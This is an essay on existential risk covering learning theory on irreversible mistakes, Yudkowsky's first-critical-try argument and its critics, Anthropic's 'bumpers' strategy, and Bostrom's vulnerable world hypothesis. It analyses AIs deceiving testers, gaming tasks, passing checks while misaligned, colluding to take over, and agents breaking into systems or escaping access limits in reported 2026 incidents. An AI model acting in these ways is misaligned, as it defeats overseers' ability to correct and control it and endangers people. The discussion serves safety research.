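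Nobody needs to plan for infinite time, and even a very small natural extinction risk would rule out surviving forever if it never fell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites the very low estimate of this risk that Rodriguez used, then sets it aside to study the dangers people create. Over any finite period, the chance of survival depends on the total hazard within it. The third case is therefore safer than the first over 100 centuries, although both eventually end in extinction. On Aird's reading, existential security sets a limit on this total hazard.

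### Whether the hazard will fall

Many people who think existential risk is high also think it will soon drop. On this view, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad begins with a simple model of Ord's, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1 percent it is worth almost a thousand. If people cut this century's risk by some fraction f and leave later risks alone, the expected value of the future rises by fv, whatever r is. When the risk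 is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the people saved have a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Anyone who holds that the danger is great, and that reducing it this century is worth vastly more than other good causes, must also assume that the danger will end. Thorstad works out what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk were 20 percent a century during the time of perils. If the perils lasted two centuries and the risk then fell to 0.01 percent, the cut would be worth 160 centuries. If the risk fell only to 1 percent, the cut would be worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils lasted twenty centuries, the cut would be worth about three centuries even if the risk then fell to 0.01 percent. He compares this to a person facing a 20 percent daily chance of dying. Someone who faces it for a weekend has a good reason to spend heavily on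 safety, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in either about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity among nations, for instance, would make governments care about more of the people at risk. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting all nations would make safety at most twenty times as important to each of these countries. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change. He leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence might end the danger by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage it.

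In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner offered a more detailed economic reason for hope, arguing that growing wealth would first raise existential risk and then lower it. This would give an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the inverted U that some economists see in the relation between income and pollution. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable to protect, so they spend more on safety. In the same draft, he conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth raised risk strongly and returns to research diminished quickly.

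Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises several objections. Aschenbrenner's draft treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord and others oppose developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one toward Earth. Finally, the draft described a society that allocates its resources optimally, whereas real countries each bear only a fraction of a global risk and would prefer that others pay to reduce it.

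Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology raises the hazard. The hazard is now proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety, and α and β are positive constants. If x stays fixed, the hazard rises forever as technology advances. But a planner who grows richer chooses to lower x. If the benefit of extra consumption declines steeply enough, the planner lowers x so quickly that the total hazard is finite. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

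They also argue that halting technological development would not make a society safe. If existing technology carries a constant risk of catastrophe, a society that stops developing will eventually suffer one. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and after enough repetitions one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. If risk eventually declines as technology advances, faster progress shortens the time people spend at the dangerous stages.

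This conclusion depends on safety keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard equals A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and the second factor reflects safety measures that improve over time at their own pace. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is finite. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. The argument also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology, as in a risky experiment, because a society can then avoid the danger by no longer experimenting. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

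They believe that their rebuilt model withstands Thorstad's criticism, and it does answer his complaint about consumption. His complaint about optimal allocation is harder to answer, because no planner allocates the world's resources. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also mentions that lack of coordination could keep the curve from turning down. The economists have shown that a sensible and united society could reduce the hazard fast enough. That is some reason for hope, but not much evidence that the existing society will do it.

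### Why a low error rate is not enough

The same arithmetic causes trouble in learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs and other learners can improve with experience. In the branch called online learning, the learner faces a situation in each round, acts and receives a payoff. There is no practice period, so every mistake counts. The learner's regret is the total payoff a good policy would have earned minus the learner's own total. Researchers usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round approaches zero.

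But average regret can approach zero even as the number of mistakes grows without limit. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so by the usual standard it is learning well. But if each mistake has a 5 percent chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving the first 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Its hazard per round falls, like the hazard in the third case of the table, but too slowly for its sum over all rounds to be finite.

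Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Some researchers assume that the learner's actions have no lasting effect on its surroundings. Others return the learner to its starting point at regular intervals, or assume that it can always get from any state to any other. These assumptions all exclude traps, which are states, or groups of states, that a learner can enter but never leave.

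Once traps are possible, no learner can guarantee success by experiment alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner that has tried neither cannot tell them apart, and its first choice permanently determines which reward it gets.

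### Agents that explore everything

A researcher could set a weaker standard, requiring only that a learner eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, rather than as well as one that never fell into a trap. Learning theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if it meets this standard in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The standard is lenient because an agent stuck in a trap meets it automatically once no available action would help.

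Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent no longer has recurring opportunities to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, which would mean nearly perfect rewards from then on.

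Their proof relies on the agent having to try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions ten times, with poor results, and stops for good. Its experience is consistent with an environment in which the eleventh try would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible environment cannot ignore that one, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after the eleventh try. If some sequence of actions has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it in certain recurring circumstances, the agent's chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k. This is the case of a constant hazard, in which the chance of survival tends to zero as k grows.

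One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could not settle the question without jumping, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have to do.

An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may never find the best option. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that weighs possible environments by their probability and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In their example, one action always pays 1/2, while another pays nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. The second action is worth trying early on, but if it still pays nothing at step 100, it is so unlikely ever to pay that the agent does better to give it up. If the agent is wrong, it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues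 consider this behavior reasonable given their theorem.

They also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor takes over more often when watching it act is likely to be more informative. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor need not be skillful, but Mentee's designers have to trust it not to cause the disaster they fear. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid a very dangerous course of action without being able to recognize the danger, simply because the action is complicated and unfamiliar.

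### What a mentor makes possible

Plaut and colleagues studied more precisely how much help a learner needs. In their 2024 model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was.

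In any round, the learner may ask a mentor to show it what he would do in that situation. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may not be the best one. Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero.

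The learner must be able to rely on similar situations to learn anything about those in which it has not asked the mentor. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let x be the present situation and x′ an earlier one. If the learner does in x what the mentor would do in x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. For example, if the mentor brakes when an obstacle is 20 meters away, braking at 21 meters is probably about as safe.

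They first prove that any learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds will, on some problems, have regret approaching 1, the worst possible value. On these problems the mentor certainly avoids catastrophe and the learner almost certainly causes one. So in general, a learner can avoid this risk only by continuing to ask for help at a steady rate.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. There are two actions, and knowing which is right in one section doesn't help the learner choose in any other. Suppose there are a million sections, and the learner faces a hundred million rounds and asks for help 10,000 times. It then never asks for help in at least 99 percent of the sections, and there it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. Local generalization limits the risk from each wrong guess, which with L equal to 1 is on average a 1 in 4 million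 chance of catastrophe. But the learner makes nearly 50 million wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving all of them is about 4 in a million.

Help becomes effective when the mentor's policy has a simpler pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The VC dimension measures how complicated such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of situations for which the policies can produce every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" have a VC dimension of 1. They prove that a learner can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and the situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The learner can also succeed against an opponent who chooses every situation exactly, if a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension is finite.

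To keep mistakes rare, their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally queries the mentor at random. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take.

The number of mistakes may still grow over time. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the guarantee for a million rounds allows about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the total added risk is about 1 percent. The learner in the earlier example also made 100 mistakes, but each was 5 percent likely to be fatal, so it almost certainly died.

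This safety requires about 100,000 questions in the same million rounds, and many more when situations are harder to describe. If describing a situation takes ten numbers instead of one, the same formulas give about 720,000 questions and an added risk of 52 percent. The guarantee improves very slowly as the number of rounds grows.

In the 2024 model, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers learners that must also achieve something, in environments where their actions determine which states they reach next and some states are traps. It measures regret by comparing the rewards of the learner and the mentor when both begin in the same state and then act independently, so a learner that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. Under similar assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that average regret approaches zero and that, as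 in the 2024 model, so does the share of rounds in which the learner needs help, even if there are infinitely many possible states.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for a finite number of states. According to Plaut and colleagues, her learner can eventually do as well as the best policy, even if the mentor does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Cohen and colleagues explain that the learner takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This would not work for a learner that never meets exactly the same state twice, so Plaut and colleagues rely on similarity.

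### From learners to civilizations

Like the learner in the 2024 model, a civilization sees whether it has survived but not how likely that was. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, it would have a 45 percent chance of lasting 80 years. Eighty years with nuclear weapons and no catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that the yearly hazard is much lower than 1 percent. We learn more from near misses such as the one aboard B-59, though we still have to guess how close each one came to catastrophe.

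The impossibility results carry over less directly. Plaut and colleagues prove theirs for the worst case, and real dangers need not be as hard to learn about as possible. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem must treat as possible every environment that a computer could simulate. People can use physics to dismiss most of these, and they can decide never to try something. Cohen and colleagues also count an agent as incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. For a person, that would usually mean a severe loss of freedom, but a civilization might reach the same condition by spreading so widely that no single error could end it, which most people would consider security.

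The positive results hold only if there is a mentor who already knows which actions are safe, and humanity has no such mentor. If a mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly will eventually cause one too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such a learner at all, but humanity cannot leave its own situation to someone else.

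Scientific theory, lists of known dangers, and past practice could each partly replace a mentor. Theory and lists can identify some fatal actions before anyone takes them, although any dangers missing from a list would still add to the hazard. Past practice shows what people have survived, but it is less help with a new technology, which is the kind of unfamiliar situation in which the learner would stop and ask the mentor.

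Analogy can extend that experience, as when chemists test a drug on animals before giving it to patients. But analogy works only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Massengill's elixir must have seemed very close to the tablets that patients had taken safely, but the solvent made it deadly.

Caution can help when theory and analogy give no guidance, because people can decline a new step they are unsure about. But while a learner adds no danger by copying a safe mentor, a civilization that holds back still has to live with its existing weapons and pathogens. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that standing still carries a constant hazard, caution about new steps can make each century safer, but the total hazard over all future centuries can be finite only if people also keep reducing existing dangers.

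## The argument that some attempts must succeed the first time

Even without a mentor, people can usually practice on a smaller or safer version of a dangerous task before they attempt it for real. The first-critical-try argument is about tasks for which such practice may not teach them enough. A critical try is an attempt whose failure prevents any further attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people will face a critical try if they build an AI far more capable than themselves.

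Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky thinks alignment, which means getting an AI to act as its makers intend, has to work the first time. He set a low standard for success, writing that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible. Given a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expected people to work out which ideas were sound, and he thought most of the danger came from not having the retries.

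Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast the time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can still correct it, with the time after, when the engineers' methods must already work. Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) because he believed many people in AI safety kept misrepresenting it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

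### The premises

The argument begins with a forecast that AI systems will eventually be able to kill or disempower everyone. Yudkowsky's examples in 2022 included a system that could design self-replicating molecular machines and pay somebody to assemble the first of them, and one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. If such a system turned against people and succeeded, nobody could try again. So any experiment that people can be sure of surviving has to use a system without this power. The last premise is that these experiments will not teach people enough about the systems that do have it.

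The first three premises show that people will make a critical try, but not that it will probably fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the premise that people learn little from the safe experiments, and some reason to think that an AI would turn against people if its makers had not learned enough.

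Yudkowsky gives several reasons for thinking that lessons from weaker AIs will carry over badly to more capable ones. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may already be fatal when they first appear. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its testers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, about half of all the problems would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive their testers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict them, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked when the problems arose outside the laboratory.

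He also compares the tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. The borrower can work out that ten dollars is not worth stealing, so even an honest report of how he handled it is little evidence of what he would do with a billion.

People could avoid the critical try by never building such a system, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if the most careful developer held back, a less careful one would soon go ahead, because computer chips were everywhere and knowledge of the methods kept spreading. He therefore believes that people face a deadline as well as a critical try. A reader of his 2026 essay used an asteroid to explain the difference. If people have time to send a mission to deflect the asteroid, see the result and send another, they face a deadline, but the first mission is not a critical try. If they rely on a shield close to Earth that only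 the asteroid's arrival can test, they are making a critical try, however many years they spend on the shield.

### Mars Observer

Yudkowsky draws his main evidence about preparation from engineering. Besides the loss of Viking Lander 1, he discusses Mars Observer, a spacecraft NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the long flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

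NASA had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. Its engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had spent years thinking about what might go wrong. Yudkowsky grants that without all this the mission would have failed much sooner. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness, and people "had not learned enough" from the earlier probes to get this one to Mars.

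He argues that AI developers understand the inside of their systems far less well than NASA understood valves and vapor. He also thinks the step from a weak AI to a superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. If preparation could fall short for Mars Observer, it is more likely to fall short for a superintelligence.

Mars Observer shows that good preparation does not guarantee success, but one failure is weak evidence of how often good preparation fails. Yudkowsky himself says that engineers who work this carefully succeed with space probes more often than not. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as a difficult technical feat that people got right the first time, after practicing in conditions that were similar enough. Viking Lander 1 landed safely on Mars on NASA's first attempt. The chance of getting superintelligence right the first time depends on whether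 building it resembles these projects, in which engineers understood most of what they were doing. Yudkowsky's comparison with NASA gives a good reason to doubt that it does, but no way to calculate the odds.

Yudkowsky thinks competent engineers succeed partly because they know which projects to refuse. If somebody asked an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that would stop people from aging, she would say no, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. She could tell that the task was hard without first infecting humanity. He believes a wise engineer would refuse to build a superintelligence for the same reason.

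One of his readers objected that a worldwide ban on building one would also have to work the first time. The ban would have to hold until people knew how to proceed safely, but it would not have to work perfectly from the start. If a government discovered an illegal project in time, it could stop the project and tighten the rules.

### The Maginot Line

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. The forts had underground supply railways and air conditioning, and Yudkowsky believes they would easily have won the First World War. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell.

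The case is meant to show that experience can leave people confidently wrong, and that a disaster can unfold step by step and still be too fast to correct. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but the time between them was too short for France to rebuild defenses that had taken years to construct.

Yudkowsky also uses the case to accuse his critics of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share some feature of its parts. He imagines French officials who deny that they have only one chance against Germany, since there will be many clashes and the country will not fall when one soldier does. The officials are right that there will be many clashes, but France still has only one chance at the war as a whole. Similarly, the founders of a shoe company can try many shoe designs, but they usually get only one try at the company before the money runs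 out.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI involves no critical try because most mistakes with it are harmless, but it doesn't address the claim that harmless mistakes teach people how to avoid the fatal one. For example, a company that has worn out fifty prototypes is more likely to sell a good shoe.

Several readers thought the example got the history wrong. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux, who explains that the Maginot Line was supposed to channel a German attack through the Low Countries, where the French could meet it head on. On this account, the forts worked as intended, and the Allies lost because the Germans also attacked through the Ardennes, south of the main Allied forces, and encircled them. Another reader replied that French war games had revealed this danger and that the high command had dismissed it.

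The reply preserves the claim that France had only one try, but it makes the example weaker evidence about testing. The war games were survivable trials, and they revealed the weakness that proved fatal. The commanders failed to act on a lesson that would have applied in the war.

Germany also had only one try at its attack through the Ardennes, and the attack succeeded, so having a single chance does not by itself make failure likely. One reader asked whether an AI that tried to take over the world would also have to succeed on its first try, as its makers must. It might, but unless its defeat prevented later attempts, people would have to defeat those too.

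France's defeat was not final either, because it had allies who had not fallen. They liberated the country in 1944, and it has since had many chances to reconsider its defenses. If an AI disempowered all of humanity, no comparable ally would be left to help.

### Whether any AI need have so much power

Carlsmith questions the premise that a single system will one day have a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four ways AIs could have this advantage.

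An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith thinks people should try never to create such an AI, and that they could succeed by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI. This would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if one developer were far ahead of the others.

A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over together and are able to arrange it. Trying to prevent a unilateral advantage may create this one. For instance, a country may need superhuman AI guards to defend itself against a superhuman AI hacker, and the hacker and guards together might be able to overpower everyone. People could try to keep AIs from communicating in secret, or rely more on defenses that are not AI agents. Carlsmith still expects some group of AIs to gain this advantage eventually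 if development continues.

AIs could also disempower humanity without any agreement among them, if enough of them seized power within a short time. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster might give many AIs the same opportunity at once, or one AI's rebellion might encourage others to join. Cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent this, so he considers it even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

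If the separate seizures of power would be fatal even when spread over a long period, the AIs have a long-term correlation advantage. This should be easier to avoid, because if two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes.

The critical try remains, but what would have to go wrong depends on the kind of advantage. A unilateral advantage leads to catastrophe if one AI decides to use it. The other kinds require several AIs to turn against people, though not always at around the same time. That could make catastrophe much less likely, provided that the AIs do not all share the same fault, as they might if developers trained them by the same flawed method. Rodriguez's estimates of survival after a collapse depend on a similar condition.

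Yudkowsky replies that setting AIs to restrain one another is only a plan for passing the critical try, and that everyone still dies if it fails. He compares it to putting wings on an airplane, which keep it up but do not make it weightless. He also expects superintelligences to strike bargains among themselves that leave people out. He is right that the plan would have to work the first time, but the comparison does not show how reliable it would be, since wings do keep airplanes up. His prediction about bargains might settle that if it were well supported, but there is little evidence about how superintelligences would negotiate.

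### How much people can learn beforehand

Most of Yudkowsky's informed critics accept that there will be a critical try. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano's response to "AGI Ruin", explicitly agrees. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often shifts from this claim to a different one, that people cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

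Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal. They can already build and study small models of alignment failures. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase, so they do not have to prepare a weak AI and then leap to a powerful one. AIs should also become useful for research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Christiano thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research in general, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

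He also answers the argument about deceptive AIs by saying that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, and the problems it was hiding make no difference. If they solve it, they can then study those problems. This answer assumes that they would solve deception early enough to work on the remaining problems safely. If they solved it only for systems that were already powerful enough to kill everyone, the next problem might kill them before they could learn from it.

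Christiano is not very hopeful that people will use these opportunities well. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will irreversibly disempower humanity. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what breaks. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

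Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, made a related objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". AIs might start deceiving people while they were still bad at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and learn.

In "AGI Ruin," Yudkowsky acknowledged that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. A reader who defended the 2026 essay explained that the question is whether people will learn enough.

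Marks replied in the discussion of the essay that this did not change his view. He accepts that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability. He thinks this chance depends a good deal on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs, including alignment and control research, making the world harder to attack, and getting the weaker AIs to help. How much this preparation achieves depends on how long it lasts, how well people carry it out, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky has not addressed the most plausible reasons to expect this work to help.

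The two sides mainly disagree about how much of what people learn from survivable failures will still hold when failure is fatal. The learner that Plaut and colleagues describe has the same problem, since it can safely reuse a mentor's choice only in similar situations. Christiano in effect expects developers to move through a series of similar situations, testing their methods as they go, while Yudkowsky expects at least one step after which the old lessons no longer apply.

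Each new generation of AI provides some evidence, because developers can see whether methods that worked on the last one still work. A long run of successes would support Christiano's view. But one reader pointed out that a space capsule behaves the same with a dummy on board as with an astronaut, while a sufficiently capable AI may recognize a test and behave differently when the stakes are real. In that case, a long run of successes would show only that the AI does well on tests.

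### First by degree

Another reader argued in a comment on the essay that an attempt can be more or less "first". The first rocket to reach orbit had to work in conditions that no earlier rocket had met. After ten identical capsules have safely carried crews to a space station, the next flight differs only in its astronauts. The commenter expected the first AI that could take control of its own development to be much more like the first rocket.

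The same commenter expected several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next and any generation might turn out badly. If there were two tries, each with an independent one-third chance of failure, the chance of surviving both would be 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44 percent. The commenter expected the series to end when some generation of AIs found an alignment method that worked for all its successors. Marks also expects it to end, either in catastrophe or with people handing control to AIs that can manage everything afterward. Other readers doubted that any method would keep working through endless generations, and one pointed out that long-term survival would then require the risks to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

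It is also unclear what counts as one try. A third commenter mentioned as candidates the whole project of handing research over to AIs, the first moment when all existing AIs could take over if they conspired, and the superintelligence they would eventually build. Someone who counts only the superintelligence may think the critical try is far off, even though the AIs that will design it can already sabotage the work.

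Treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree suggests two kinds of precaution. Realistic tests can make the real attempt less like a first one, and monitoring and backup defenses can reduce the chance that a failure is irrecoverable.

### Catching failures in time

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a strategy that relies on catching and correcting misalignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and examine it for misalignment in many ways. If they found warning signs, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would release the model only when the signs had disappeared, and would keep monitoring it afterward.

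The strategy makes misalignment less like a fatal error and more like a miscalculation that an engineer finds before anyone builds the bridge. It depends on some known method detecting any misalignment that could cause unrecoverable harm before the harm occurs. Anthropic expects about half a dozen good, largely independent checks to be enough for early systems with roughly human-expert abilities. As a limited example, it cites tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 that revealed signs the model was gaming its programming tasks. Changes to training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

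If developers keep retraining until a model passes every check, they may end up with one that is merely good at passing checks. The risk depends partly on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose that aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1 percent of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the chance is about 50 percent. Both figures assume that repeated training does not make misaligned models better at passing. Anthropic thinks it might be able to repeat the process thousands of times if it has many excellent checks, but that a handful of repetitions could be too many if it has only two or three checks.

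Anthropic also says that the strategy's main assumptions are likely to fail for AIs that reason much better than people, because such systems might evade the checks in ways that no human tester had imagined. It hopes that by then, earlier, well-aligned AIs will be doing much of the safety research. It admits that its understanding of these early systems will probably be closer to today's machine learning than to aerospace engineering. Yudkowsky would see this as a reason to stop, since even aerospace engineers lost Mars Observer. Anthropic answers that developers probably will not have time to gain a deeper understanding first, so they should prepare to find and fix their mistakes.

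Some mistakes of this kind have already happened. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests, and both companies paused some of their work and changed their safeguards. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company again paused work with its most capable models.

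These incidents partly support Christiano and Marks, because AIs misbehaved while people could still stop them, and developers responded. They also suggest that real events can put more pressure on companies than Christiano feared in 2022, at least when an AI harms somebody outside the company. The earlier changes did not prevent the September escape, though that escape may have had a different cause.

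We can learn much less from the incidents about whether the lessons will carry over to AIs that could disempower everyone. The agents involved did not have that power, and people found out what they had done. Developers can learn whether their new safeguards hold against the next generation of similar agents, but not whether they would hold against an AI that understood the safeguards better than its makers did and waited to act until no one could stop it.

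## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Yudkowsky's argument is about a single technology, while Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers everything people might invent, including machines, ideas and ways of organizing society. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and calls a technology a black ball if by default it destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but "we cannot un-invent", so a society that drew one could not correct the mistake by putting it back.

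The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The capacity for global governance is also limited, so countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake. The world's many people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

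Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable on the available evidence to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because people might change the default condition in time.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

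Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. He would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the idea. If he had persuaded the American government to close university physics departments, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery independently. The police could have seized batteries and window panes, but no modern society can do without metal. Eventually people would have begun destroying cities, out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

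We avoided this because physics happens to make the material for nuclear weapons hard to produce, which is the main difficulty in building them. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that energy is not the obstacle, since the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to this group and be impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and they would not need to cooperate if each could destroy a city. A weapon that is harder to make can have the same effect if it does more damage. If five moderately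 skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. But if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

People would learn much from the first attack, but that would not stop the next attacker, who already knows how the weapon works and does not mind being caught. The first attack might even give others the idea. Inspectors were able to collect nearly all the bottles of elixir in 1937, but there would be no way to take back knowledge that thousands of people already had. If the attacks came one city at a time, survivors might still respond, and Bostrom expects that they would support very drastic measures. They would not have that chance if a germ killed billions at its first release.

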